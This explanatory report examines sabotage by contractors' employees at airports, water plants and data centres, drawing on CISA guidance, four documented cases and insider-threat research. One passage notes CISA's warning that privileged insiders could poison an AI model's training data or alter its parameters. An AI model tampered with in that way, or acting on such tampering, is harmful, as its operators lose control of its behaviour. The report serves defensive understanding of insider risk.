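# Sabotage by contractors' employees in critical infrastructure and AI facilities

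## What is a contractor insider?

A contractor insider is someone who works for an outside firm and whose authorised access or knowledge would let them harm the organisation they serve. Airports, power plants, water works and data centres rely on outside firms to service pumps, maintain the lines that carry radar data, run the cooling plant and update computers, and the people those firms send need keys, badges and passwords to do this work. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and nearly everyone it describes does the job without causing harm. The exceptions can do great damage, as in 2014, when a contractor's technician set fire to an air traffic control centre near Chicago.

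### Who counts as an insider

The usual American definition of an insider comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that advises owners of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone an organisation has ever trusted with access to its people, buildings, equipment, networks or other resources, or anyone with inside knowledge of them. Its examples include employees, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair workers who carry a badge. A contractor's employee therefore counts as an insider if they meet either condition.

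CISA also has a category for "third-party threats", meaning contractors or vendors who are not formal members of the organisation but have some access to it. It divides these into direct threats, which are individuals, and indirect threats, which are mostly flaws in systems. Only the individuals are contractor insiders. The category is a little awkward because CISA lists it alongside intentional and unintentional threats, even though a contractor's employee can be malicious or careless.

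These definitions predate the current edition of CISA's main publication on the subject, the Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, which the agency first issued in 2020 and revised on 9 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA wrote it for security and human resources staff who run insider threat programmes and for leaders at any level. The revision adds case studies, statistics, and material on remote work, artificial intelligence, access control, visitor screening and employees who leave on bad terms. The guide covers much more than sabotage, including workplace violence and the careless handling of data. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* summarises a good programme as one that identifies the most important assets, assesses the risk that individuals pose, tries to reach a troubled person before any harm occurs,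 and controls access to limit deliberate and accidental damage.

Press accounts of the new material on AI differ. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), CISA warns that insiders with privileged access (rights to change or switch off a system, not merely use it) could poison an AI model's training data or alter the parameters that determine its behaviour. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) describes a narrower section, covering only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees. The narrower description matches CISA's announcement as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, but Security Today's examples are specific enough that they probably come from the guide's text.

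"Insider" here means a person, though some security vendors now use the word for AI agents too. Two of the executives quoted in *Security Experts Discuss CISA’s Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026) use it this way.

### From the operator to the individual

Suppose a city water utility signs a maintenance contract with an engineering company. The utility is the operator, which means it is responsible to customers and regulators for the service, whoever does the work. The engineering company is the prime contractor. It does most of the work itself but passes instrument calibration to a smaller firm, the subcontractor. The subcontractor is short of staff in summer and takes on a technician through a temporary-employment agency, so there are three firms between the utility and the technician who comes to its site.

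Each link is a contract between two firms, and a duty in one contract binds firms further down only if each buyer writes it into the next contract. Suppose the utility wants a background check on every worker, and notice within a day when one leaves. The prime contractor has to put the same terms, which lawyers call flow-down clauses, into its subcontract, and the subcontractor has to put them into its agreement with the agency. If one firm omits a clause, the firms below it are not bound by that duty, and the utility may not find out.

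The technician's supervisor may know that he has just lost out on a permanent job he expected, or that his assignment ends on Friday. The utility issued his badge, but it learns this only if three firms pass the information back up the chain. It can refuse him entry or cancel his accounts, but it does not set his pay, hear his complaints or decide where he works next.

Security Today reports that CISA recommends organisations form a group of physical security, human resources, information technology, legal and privacy staff to combine what each knows about worrying conduct. But the personnel file of a contractor's employee belongs to another company, so an operator that follows this advice could still lack the facts that human resources would normally contribute.

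### The access that the work requires

A contractor's employee may need to reach the equipment by hand, to use a computer on the site, or to connect from somewhere else. The jobs themselves are mundane:

| | Water plant | Air traffic centre | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | A mechanic enters the pump house to replace a worn seal | A telecommunications technician enters the equipment room to change a power supply | An electrician tests the backup generator |
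| **On-site computer** | A controls engineer updates the program that doses chlorine | A technician uses a maintenance terminal to check the circuits that carry radio and radar data | A cooling contractor adjusts temperature settings at the building-management workstation |
| **Remote** | An engineer logs in from the office to find out why a tank-level alarm keeps sounding | A telephone company's staff run a diagnostic on the line to a distant radar | A manufacturer's support desk reads the condition of the backup batteries |

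Several of these jobs involve operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and cooling systems. A mistake or a malicious command can move water or cut power, and restoring files from a backup does not undo those physical effects.

Each kind of access leaves different records. A door reader records when a badge opened the equipment room, but not what happened inside. A computer can log every command under an account name, but if a crew shares the account, the log does not identify the person. Someone who connects remotely works without a colleague in the room. The categories also overlap. A technician who is allowed to open a cabinet can often use the terminal inside it, and SecureWorld notes that the 2026 guide covers how remote work has blurred the boundary between physical and digital access. An operator that manages badges in one office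 and passwords in another may have nobody who can list everything a given contractor's employee can access.

### Sabotage, and what resembles it

Sabotage is deliberate damage, disruption or corruption of a system. CISA similarly defines it as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure. Its examples include damaging facilities, deleting code, contaminating clean spaces and failing to follow maintenance or IT procedures. An omission can therefore be sabotage, as when a technician who wants a machine to fail doesn't change its filter but signs the sheet to say that he did.

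CISA defines virtual sabotage as using technical means to "disrupt or stop" normal business operations. That wording fits an outage better than a system that keeps running but produces wrong results, as when someone deliberately sets a sensor to read low or alters a test score. The word "corruption" in the definition above is meant to cover such cases.

Honest error is the hardest thing to tell from sabotage because the act can be identical. A mistyped command leaves the same line in a log as a malicious one. MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource* describes CISA guidance from January 2026 that addresses both calculated harm and unintentional mistakes. Within error, CISA separates accident from negligence, in which a person knows the rule and ignores it. A technician might skip a filter to get home early, which is negligence, or to make the machine fail, which is sabotage.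 Investigators have to infer the purpose from other evidence, such as an earlier threat or an attempt to hide the traces.

Error is also much more common than malice, according to Mika Aalto, chief executive of the training company Hoxhunt, who told Alger that he does not expect this ever to change. He has an interest in saying so, because his company sells defences against error. Security Today reports that CISA cites research in which the average annualised cost of insider incidents rose from $16.2 million to $17.4 million between 2023 and 2024, and incidents took an average of 81 days to contain. These figures include carelessness as well as malice, so they are not estimates of what sabotage costs or how long it lasts.

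Unlike a saboteur, a thief of secrets usually wants the system to keep working and the owner to notice nothing. The evidence of theft is data taken out of the organisation, whereas sabotage may involve moving no data. One person can do both, for instance by copying files (theft) and then deleting the originals (sabotage). Much of the survey evidence on insiders covers only data loss. SecureWorld quotes industry research in which 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders within 18 months, but that figure does not measure how often insiders damage equipment such as pumps or servers.

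An outsider who logs in with a stolen password may at first look just like the employee whose account it is, as Gary Barlet of the security vendor Illumio points out in FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, another vendor, told Alger that he counts these cases as insider incidents and calls the account's owner a "compromised insider". That grouping is misleading for a study of sabotage by workers, because the worker is a victim and the operator never gave the attacker any access, though it makes some sense for a team that watches logins. The defences also differ, since a stronger check at login can stop the thief but not a person who is entitled to log in. If the worker hands over the password on purpose, the worker is an insider who has taken part in the attack, which CISA calls a collusive threat.

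### Cases at the edge

A technician whose contract ended last week but whose badge still opens the gate is an insider. CISA's definition covers anyone who "has or had" access, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* likewise refers to "current or prior" access. CISA's definition also covers a technician whose badge and accounts stopped working the day he left, because he remembers the layout and the routines. That seems too broad for this report. If he has to break in, he is an outsider with unusually good information, and the defences that matter are fences and locks. Whether he counts as an insider therefore depends on offboarding, the removal of badges, accounts and keys when a person leaves a job or changes assignment. According to Security Today, the steps CISA advises for involuntary departures include removing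 physical and remote access, recovering equipment and preventing any later unescorted entry. An operator can take those steps only once it knows that the person has left, and it relies on another firm to report the departure of a subcontractor's employee.

The temporary hire from the water utility example is an insider from his first shift, even if nobody at the utility knows his name. Haber's list of insiders includes temporary staff, and CISA's example of a repair worker with a badge is similar. A short stay or a low rank may limit what he can reach, but he is still an insider. If the crew lends him a colleague's badge because his own has not arrived, the operator's records will show the wrong person in the room, but the operator's contractor did bring him there to work.

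Someone who gets the job under a false identity is an insider from the time of hiring, because the operator issues the account to that person. A thief with a stolen password also pretends to be someone else, but the account's rightful owner might notice strange activity and report it. The impostor's account has no other owner, and every login check will succeed because the person who logs in is the person who was given the account.

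### Why safety engineering does not cover sabotage

Engineers who design this sort of plant already assume that equipment will break, and their main remedy is redundancy. Suppose a pump fails to start once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, a failure probability *p* of 0.001. If a second, equally reliable pump fails independently of the first, the chance of losing both is *p*², or one in a million.

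Engineers know this estimate is too optimistic, because a flood, a bad batch of fuel or the same maintenance mistake can disable both pumps at once. They call this a common-cause failure. A standard correction, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share *β* of each pump's failures also disables the other pump. The chance of losing both is then about *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². With *β* at 5%, the chance is roughly one in 20,000, which is still small but about fifty times the first estimate.

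The formula leaves out the chance that someone disables both pumps on purpose. Let *a* be the chance that, when the plant needs the pumps, someone with access to both is trying to disable them, and let *s* be the chance that the attempt succeeds. Sabotage then adds about *a* × *s* to the total. If one badge opens both pump rooms, *s* may be close to 1, however reliable the pumps are. Adding a third pump in the same building makes it less likely that all the pumps fail at random but barely changes *a* × *s*, which would fall if the added pump were one this person could not reach.

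Saboteurs who know the safeguards can wait until the backup is out of service for repair and silence the alarm first, whereas a random fault would coincide with these conditions only by chance. A maintenance worker knows the repair schedule and may have written it. Safety engineering also relies on regular tests to find hidden faults before they cause harm, but the saboteur may be the person who carries out the test and signs the form. Safety and security aims sometimes conflict. For example, a safety engineer wants the emergency shutdown switch within everyone's reach, while a security officer would prefer to limit access to it.

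Much of safety engineering still helps against sabotage. A fire door holds back a fire whether it was set deliberately or started by accident, and spare capacity at another site is useful after any loss. But it is hard to work out how much protection a plant has. Engineers can estimate *p* from years of records on thousands of similar pumps. Nobody has comparable records for *a*, which depends on who has access this year and what has happened to them lately.

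## What happened when contractors' employees sabotaged the systems they ran?

Public records of sabotage by contractors' employees are scarce. The most detailed is *FAA's Contingency Plans and Security Protocols Were Insufficient* (2015), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that covers the fire at the Chicago air traffic control centre on 26 September 2014. Six members of Congress from Illinois requested the audit. Three other cases, at a sewage network, a water plant and a company that hosted government databases, are documented in less detail, mostly by courts and prosecutors.

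### The fire at Chicago Center

Chicago Center, in Aurora, Illinois, is one of 21 centres from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs aircraft flying above 18,000 feet. Radar data and flight plans for the surrounding airports also pass through it. Harris Corporation, the contractor, owned and maintained the telecommunications network that carried this information, and leased it to the FAA, the operator.

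The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Brian Howard* identifies Brian Howard as the man who set the fire. Lowy (2014) reported for the Associated Press, in *FAA to review security protocols after Chicago air traffic control fire*, that Howard worked for Harris and that, according to the authorities, he also tried to kill himself. He had worked at the centre for about seven years and held a security clearance and an FAA identity card.

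The Office of Inspector General gives no motive for Howard's sabotage, and the only change in his circumstances it records is the end of his assignment. His last scheduled shift was on 18 September. Eight days later, his card still gave him full access to the main building and the telecommunications equipment room. The FAA had no rule requiring anyone to deactivate or restrict a worker's card when the worker was due to transfer to another FAA facility, so he could get in without any guard or supervisor breaking a rule. The auditors do not state whether Harris had told the FAA that Howard's assignment was over, but without such a rule, telling the FAA might have made no difference.

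Cancelling the card would have stopped him at the door on 26 September, or at least forced him to talk his way in. It would have done nothing if he had acted on 17 September, when he still had a job to do there.

The centre had also missed a comprehensive security inspection due in August 2013, although inspectors made some supplementary visits between 2012 and 2014. FAA policy called for a comprehensive inspection every 12 to 18 months. The missed inspection probably made little difference. The FAA carried out a comprehensive inspection in October 2014, weeks after the fire, and found no significant deficiencies, so these inspections evidently did not test for the risk of insider sabotage. FAA officials told the auditors that before the fire their security policies had concentrated on threats from outside.

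### Why one fire stopped the whole centre

The network's primary and backup fibre-optic routes ran independently outside the building, but inside it the primary and backup racks stood close together with no physical barrier between them. Anyone who could enter the room could reach both. An industry official told the Office of Inspector General that separating the racks would be expensive, that space was limited and that the work could interrupt service. These are substantial objections in a building that has to operate day and night.

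The sprinkler system contained the fire, but its water destroyed about half of the racks. The centre had previously used a Halon gas system instead, until the gas was banned nationwide for environmental reasons. Industry experts told the auditors that a compressed-gas system would have spared some of the equipment. Three days after the fire, Michael Huerta, then head of the FAA, said that 20 of the 29 racks would need replacing, according to Lowy.

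The centre's contingency plan was only a month old and complied with FAA policy, but staff discarded it immediately. It was written for a short outage with very little traffic and had no procedure for handing the centre's airspace to its neighbours. The FAA had stopped requiring such a procedure in 2009. FAA officials explained to the Office of Inspector General that earlier outages had never lasted more than a few hours, and that the agency had never lost communications, radar, automation and flight data all at once.

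The planners had based their worst case on a history of accidents, which is a poor guide to sabotage. A recent accident had seemed to support them. In May 2014 an overheated exhaust fan at another Chicago control facility forced an evacuation of about four hours. In its reply to the audit, the FAA acknowledged that a motivated person with inside knowledge can compromise even highly redundant systems.

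Staff had no usable plan, so they turned to one from 2008, which included a map dividing Chicago's airspace among the centres at Cleveland, Indianapolis, Kansas City and Minneapolis. The map needed extensive changes to ensure that each neighbouring centre had radar and radio coverage of its share, but it gave the five centres a starting point.

The FAA also had a spare control centre in Atlantic City, New Jersey, which it had chosen to build instead of planning for such transfers. The spare centre had been officially ready for activation since 2009. But it still had the older computer system that Chicago had replaced, and the FAA said the spare centre would have needed at least four weeks to start managing traffic. Chicago Center was back to normal in 17 days.

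Chicago Center's yearly exercises, which FAA rules required, had not exposed these gaps. They were mostly table-top discussions and fire drills for support staff rather than controllers. FAA officials pointed out that nobody can safely switch off a live control system for a rehearsal, but facility staff thought simulations could still be far more realistic.

### Seventeen days of improvisation

The loss of automatic flight-plan transfer was the biggest obstacle. At Midway, Chicago's second airport, controllers had to radio each departing pilot for the aircraft's details and route, write them on a paper strip, type them into a computer and telephone the facility that would handle the climb. Pilots waited 20 to 30 minutes to leave. Midway's tower also lost the labels that identify each aircraft on the display controllers use to prevent runway collisions. The facility that handles approaches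 to the Chicago airports lost its long-range radar data, which came through Chicago Center.

Several officials told the Office of Inspector General that they had not realised how much they depended on the centre. The centre's staff had lost internet and telephone service, so they used their personal mobile phones to send airspace maps to other facilities. About 180 of its controllers travelled to neighbouring facilities, where the local controllers did not know Chicago's airspace. The tower at Champaign, Illinois, handled up to four times its usual traffic.

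The FAA maintained that safety was never compromised, while the auditors wrote that manual processing had added unnecessary risk to the system. Both can be true, since an operation can avoid accidents with a smaller margin for error.

To restore service by 13 October, the FAA and its contractors built and installed more than 20 racks, replaced ten miles of cable and restored 835 circuits. They then flew an inspection of the entire airspace to check that every frequency worked. The FAA put its recovery costs at about $5.3 million, including nearly $1.3 million for overtime, the largest item. That estimate excludes the new network equipment, which Harris paid for. Airlines and other aviation businesses, which had no say in who could enter the equipment room, reportedly lost more than $350 million. The auditors do not explain how that figure was calculated, so it indicates only the scale of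 the losses.

Accounts of how quickly flights resumed also differ. Lowy reported that on the third day Huerta said O'Hare, the city's main airport, was back to 60% of normal service and Midway to 75%. A year later, in a letter replying to the audit and defending its performance, the FAA claimed more than 80% at O'Hare and more than 90% at Midway within three days. The FAA may have counted differently, or traffic may have picked up after Huerta spoke.

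### What the FAA undertook to change

The FAA reviewed its contingency plans and its security in the weeks after the fire. The security review produced 42 recommendations, 24 of which the agency considered essential. The specific findings are confidential under federal rules on sensitive security information, but the FAA made its broad plans public. It would reassess risks from the outer fence to the equipment rooms, install better access controls, train managers and staff to recognise signs of an insider threat, and re-evaluate security at 77 major facilities.

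Most of this depended on money the FAA did not yet have. It requested $11.3 million for fiscal year 2016 to begin the work. The request included $1 million and two full-time posts for programmes to counter insider threats, foreign intelligence and cyber-espionage.

The Office of Inspector General added seven recommendations of its own, and the FAA accepted them all. One was to evaluate the cost and feasibility of physically separating primary and backup equipment when making future investments in critical communications, but it did not cover existing equipment. Another was to produce a costed plan for carrying out the 42 security recommendations. The FAA replied that it had already written the plan and expected to finish the work by 30 September 2016, provided it received the funds.

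The FAA also said it had already tightened access restrictions, begun checking more closely whether contractor companies met its security requirements, and made reviews mandatory whenever a contract or a contractor's personnel changed. This last measure most directly addresses the gap that Howard used, since it requires someone to look at a worker's access when an assignment ends. But the FAA was describing its own progress. When the auditors published in September 2015, they classed all seven of their recommendations as open until the FAA completed the promised work, so the audit is evidence of the agency's plans but doesn't confirm that it carried them out.

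The auditors expressed doubt that the FAA could meet its goal of restoring its 30 busiest airports to 90% of capacity within 24 hours of an emergency, and the airspace around an affected centre to 90% within 96 hours. The agency had not finished the technical studies needed to show whether it could. After the 2014 fire, O'Hare was still well below 90% on the third day, even by the FAA's more favourable figures.

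### Maroochy Shire and Discovery Bay

Howard had to enter a building to do his damage. In the other three cases the saboteurs, or alleged saboteurs, worked from a distance.

Vitek Boden was a site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, which had installed radio-controlled equipment at the sewage pumping stations of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. He resigned at the end of 1999 after about two years, and the shire council turned him down for a job. Between February and April 2000, he sent false commands to the pumping stations by radio on at least 46 occasions. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. The main accounts of the case are the Queensland Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Boden* (2002) and a case study by Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss, *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (2008).

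Pumps did not run when they should have and alarms did not report, which at first looked like faults in a new system. An engineer at Hunter Watertech recorded the radio traffic and concluded that a person was causing the failures. Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April and found a laptop and radio equipment inside. In 2001 a court sentenced him to two years in prison. Boden had no badge for the council to cancel, but he still knew the system and had equipment that could control it, so the council would have had to change the system itself to shut him out. The case also shows that an operator can mistake sabotage for malfunction for a long time when each incident could plausibly be a fault.

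The case at Discovery Bay, a California town of about 15,000 people, is less certain because this account comes from the prosecution. In July 2023 the Justice Department announced a charge against Rambler Gallo, who had been an instrumentation and control technician for the private company that ran the town's water treatment plant. According to the indictment, while Gallo was employed there he installed software that let him reach the plant's network from his own computer. He resigned in December 2020. Prosecutors allege that in January 2021 he connected remotely and removed the main software at the hub of the plant's network, software that protected water pressure, filtration and chemical levels. They did not claim in the announcement that anyone fell ill.

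If the allegation is right, closing Gallo's official account would not have cut off his access. The company would also have had to find a connection that he had set up himself, and as the technician who maintained the computers, he was the person best placed to know about it.

### The deleted government databases

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored some of their data on its own servers. Prosecutors call the company Company-1, and Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* names it as Opexus. In 2015, both brothers pleaded guilty to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation, among other offences, and a court sent Muneeb to prison for three years and three months and Sohaib for two years. Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and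 Sohaib in March 2024. According to Sims, the company said it had carried out extensive background checks, but the checks evidently missed a conviction in the public record.

Opexus eventually discovered Sohaib's conviction and dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the times of the events that followed. At about 4:50 p.m., Opexus disabled Sohaib's account and remote connection. He tried to log in five minutes later and failed. Muneeb told his brother that his own access still worked. Between 4:56 and 5:52 p.m., Muneeb deleted about 96 databases. Many held records of the public's requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and some held sensitive investigative files.

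Opexus fired both brothers in the same meeting, and within minutes both tried to get back into its network. Sohaib couldn't, because Opexus had removed his access, but he was in touch with his brother, who could still log in, and a jury later convicted Sohaib of conspiracy. An employer that dismisses two people who are close to each other needs to cut off their access at the same time.

*Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, a May 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, puts the deletions at "several hours", whereas the indictment gives 56 minutes. The longer period may include that evening, when prosecutors say Muneeb copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of discrimination at work. Either way, a company that cancels accounts at the end of the working day would have been too late.

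The brothers kept company laptops as well as access to accounts. Muneeb copied the EEOC files from a company laptop he still had. According to the Justice Department's indictment, he also tried at least three times to get into a Department of Homeland Security laptop two days after his dismissal. Four days after that, he drove to Texas with a government identity card. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* adds that someone wiped both brothers' company laptops before the company got them back. Muneeb had also asked an AI tool how to clear the system's logs. The missing laptop data and his attempt to erase the logs would have made it harder to establish what had happened.

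The misconduct began before the dismissal that set off the sabotage. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the meeting, Sohaib looked up the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the EEOC and gave it to Muneeb. Someone then used it to get into that person's email. Prosecutors also say that Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and kept using them against victims' accounts until December 2025.

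Neither press release explains how Opexus noticed the deletions or whether it restored the databases from backups, so the agencies may have permanently lost far fewer than the 96 databases Muneeb deleted. Federal agents searched Sohaib's home on 12 March 2025, about three weeks after the deletions, but the arrests did not come until 3 December.

On 15 April 2026 both brothers signed plea agreements, and the judge accepted Muneeb's plea to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib then went through most of the same hearing, but when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he said no and withdrew. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) allowed prosecutors to use the statement of facts he had signed, with references to the plea removed. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit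 computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison.

The court first set Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, updated on 10 July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December as the next court date, but does not specify which brother it concerns. The court had therefore probably postponed Sohaib's hearing by 10 July. Sims reports that Muneeb has sent handwritten letters from prison asking to withdraw his plea on the grounds that his lawyer was ineffective. The July update still records the plea and does not mention a request to withdraw it.

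### The cases compared

| | Chicago Center, 2014 | Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Discovery Bay, 2021 (alleged) | Government databases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | Harris Corporation | Hunter Watertech | Private company that ran the plant | Opexus |
| **Role** | Technician, about seven years at the site | Site supervisor | Instrumentation and control technician | Staff with access to client databases |
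| **Trigger** | End of assignment; motive not in the audit | Resignation, then the council's refusal of a job | Resignation; motive unclear | Dismissal over an old conviction |
| **Access that should have been gone** | Badge, eight days after the last shift | Ability to command the pumps by radio | Remote connection from a personal computer | Muneeb's account; both brothers' laptops |
| **Damage** | No traffic control for over two weeks; reported losses above $350 million | About 800,000 litres of sewage spilled | Loss of the plant's main control software | About 96 databases deleted |
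| **Discovery** | The fire itself | An engineer's study of the radio traffic, after weeks of apparent faults | Not in the announcement | Not in the press releases |
| **Recovery** | 17 days; about $5.3 million for the FAA, plus new equipment | Clean-up of the spill | Not in the announcement | Not in the press releases |

In all four cases, the person had left the job or the assignment before the damage occurred. This doesn't establish that departure is the dangerous moment or that prompt offboarding would prevent most sabotage, because the way such cases come to light could produce the same pattern. A former worker who logs in has plainly broken the rules, which makes the act easier to notice and to prosecute. A current worker who damages a pump can call it a mistake, and if the operator believes him, there is no trial and no public record. Boden's interference was mistaken for a malfunction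 for weeks, although he was no longer supposed to be working on the system. Sabotage that leaves a system running but producing wrong results would be harder still to detect, and none of the four cases involved it.

The cases also can't show how often contractors' employees commit sabotage. That would require a count of the people who had similar access over the same 25 years and did no harm, and nobody has made one. Comparing them with operators' own staff would require the same count for staff, along with a count of sabotage by staff. All four cases involve a contractor's employee because they were chosen on that basis.

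The evidence on prevention is also skewed, because audits and trials follow controls that failed. When a cancelled badge keeps an angry technician out and he goes home, there is usually nothing to investigate. Sohaib Akhter's failed login is on record only because his brother was able to log in.

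## Why do trusted workers turn to sabotage, and does outsourcing make it likelier?

Vitek Boden had just failed to get a job with the council whose pumps he later disrupted, and the Akhter brothers had just lost their jobs. Those cases are too few to show whether disappointment at work usually comes before sabotage. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, studied more cases, and much of the later writing on saboteurs' motives draws on their work.

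### What the Secret Service and CERT found

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002, found through news and court databases and the Secret Service's computer fraud investigations. In each case, a current or former employee or contractor had deliberately misused access to an organisation's computers, mainly to do harm rather than to make money. The researchers worked backwards from the damage to when the person first had the idea, using investigative and court records and interviews with people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices. They interviewed only one of the saboteurs.

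In 92% of the cases, a particular event or series of events triggered the sabotage. The most common triggers were dismissal (47%), a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Some 85% of the saboteurs already held a grievance, nearly always about work, and 84% acted at least partly out of revenge. One city employee, passed over for finance director, deleted files from his own and a colleague's computers the day before the new director started.

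Keeney and colleagues report that 80% of the saboteurs had raised concern beforehand through conduct such as lateness, absence, arguments or poor work. In 31% of cases somebody else, usually a co-worker, knew something about the saboteur's plans or activities. One in five voiced a direct threat to someone other than the target, and only one of them also threatened his target directly.

Although the study is about critical infrastructure, none of its 49 cases was in energy, water or transport, and 63% were in information and telecommunications organisations. Keeney and colleagues also warn that organisations often do not report such incidents to the police, so the known cases may not be typical.

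### From disappointment to damage

*The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) analyzes the 30 cases with the fullest records for a common sequence. It presents that sequence as a system dynamics model, a diagram of causes and effects in which an effect can feed back into its own cause.

The sequence begins when a technician gets used to some freedom, such as keeping personal files on the company's computers. The longer nobody objects, the more he expects it to continue. When a manager reprimands him for it, he feels wronged and starts missing shifts or quarrelling, so the employer punishes him. Punishment would improve many people's behaviour, but if he takes it as a further injustice, he behaves worse and the employer punishes him more heavily. At some point he starts to prepare for sabotage, for instance by creating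 an account that nobody else knows about.

The model also includes what Moore and colleagues call a "trust trap". An employer that trusts a worker watches him less closely, so it finds fewer problems. It then takes finding fewer problems as a reason to trust him more.

A contractor's employee can go through the same sequence. *Spotlight On* (Weiland, Moore and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a scenario based on a typical case. A small organisation took on a contractor to replace its departing systems administrator and told him the permanent job would be his after six months. About three months in, he began arriving late, and he threatened the manager who raised it. The organisation hired someone else and asked the contractor to train his replacement. He created a secret account and used it to plant code that would have crippled the network a week after he left, but the new administrator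 found it in time. The organisation had good reason not to hire him, but it made a mistake by leaving him in charge of the network for a month after telling him he would not get the job.

All 30 saboteurs in the model had both unmet expectations and "personal predispositions" to sabotage, but the definitions are so broad that these figures mean less than they seem to. An unmet expectation is any assumption about an employer that turned out to be wrong, and few workers would lack one. The predispositions include arrests and serious mental illness but also poor hygiene and misuse of expenses. Moore and colleagues themselves say that nobody can generalise from their findings with confidence. The model is more useful as an account of how an employer's reasonable steps can make things worse.

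### The critical path

Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist who also advised on CERT's model, and his co-author Laura Sellers widened the account to cover spying and workplace violence. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, an article that the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published in 2015, describe four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order:

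- **Predisposition:** a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgement, trouble getting on with people, a record of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group.
- **Stressor:** a personal, professional or financial strain, such as a bereavement or a bad performance review.
- **Concerning behaviour:** conduct that colleagues or managers can see, such as security violations or arguments.
- **Poor organisational response:** the employer ignores the behaviour, investigates it badly, or dismisses the person abruptly and adds to the grievance.

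The risk grows as the elements accumulate, but a person can leave the path at any point, for example if a manager steps in sensibly. Shaw later added preparations for the act, which he calls "crime scripts", to the pathway in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*.

Of these elements, the employer can do most about its own response. Shaw and Sellers mention a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he attacked its computers, and he blamed the abrupt and humiliating way security staff had treated him. He said this after he was caught, so it may be partly an excuse.

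In Keeney and colleagues' cases, about 28% of the saboteurs had been fired: 59% were former workers, and employers had fired 48% of those. Including those laid off brings the share to about 32%. Shaw and Sellers' article needs correcting where it states that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against critical infrastructure computers. Their notes don't make clear which study they mean.

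A larger problem is that all this research starts with people who did harm. Keeney and co-authors found that 80% of saboteurs had already behaved in ways that worried someone at work. Such behaviour would be a strong clue if only 5% of the saboteurs' colleagues had done the same, but nearly worthless if 60% had. The researchers did not study those colleagues, so they cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Without that comparison, a apparent warning sign can easily mislead. In the same study, 30% of the saboteurs had an arrest record, but the criminologist Robert Brame and his co-authors estimated in 2012 that about 30% of Americans have been arrested by the age of 23.

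Hindsight is another problem, because researchers who know what a person did and then answer several hundred questions about his past will find things that look like warnings. They might also find plenty in the past of a blameless colleague. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act, and that the ability to predict who will is "not well established". An employer can still use the critical path to decide how to treat someone who is plainly in trouble, but has much less basis for using it to identify saboteurs in a workforce.

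### Saboteurs without a grievance

Shaw and Sellers also claim that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. That is doubtful for people who act out of conviction or under threat. Keeney and colleagues left out cases where the main motive was money, so their study can't show how often someone pays a worker to do damage.

Rodney Wilkinson sabotaged the Koeberg nuclear power station in South Africa out of political conviction. He had worked on its construction, and in December 1982 he planted bombs there for the African National Congress, then a banned movement fighting apartheid. The reactors had not yet started up and nobody was hurt. Because he was acting against the government, a manager watching for resentment about pay or promotion would have missed his motive.

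Bribery is even harder to spot. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty. The plot failed and became public because the employee was loyal. A worker who took the money and kept quiet might never appear in any collection of cases. Coercion is similarly hard to spot, because a technician whose family is in danger may look frightened but has no reason to complain about his employer.

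A state may recruit a person long before they start the job. According to Shaw and Sellers, Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba, may have been in contact with Cuban intelligence since her student year in Madrid. She was a spy, not a saboteur, but *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) found that the two kinds of case share many contributing factors. A government that controls a worker with privileged access could ask for either espionage or sabotage.

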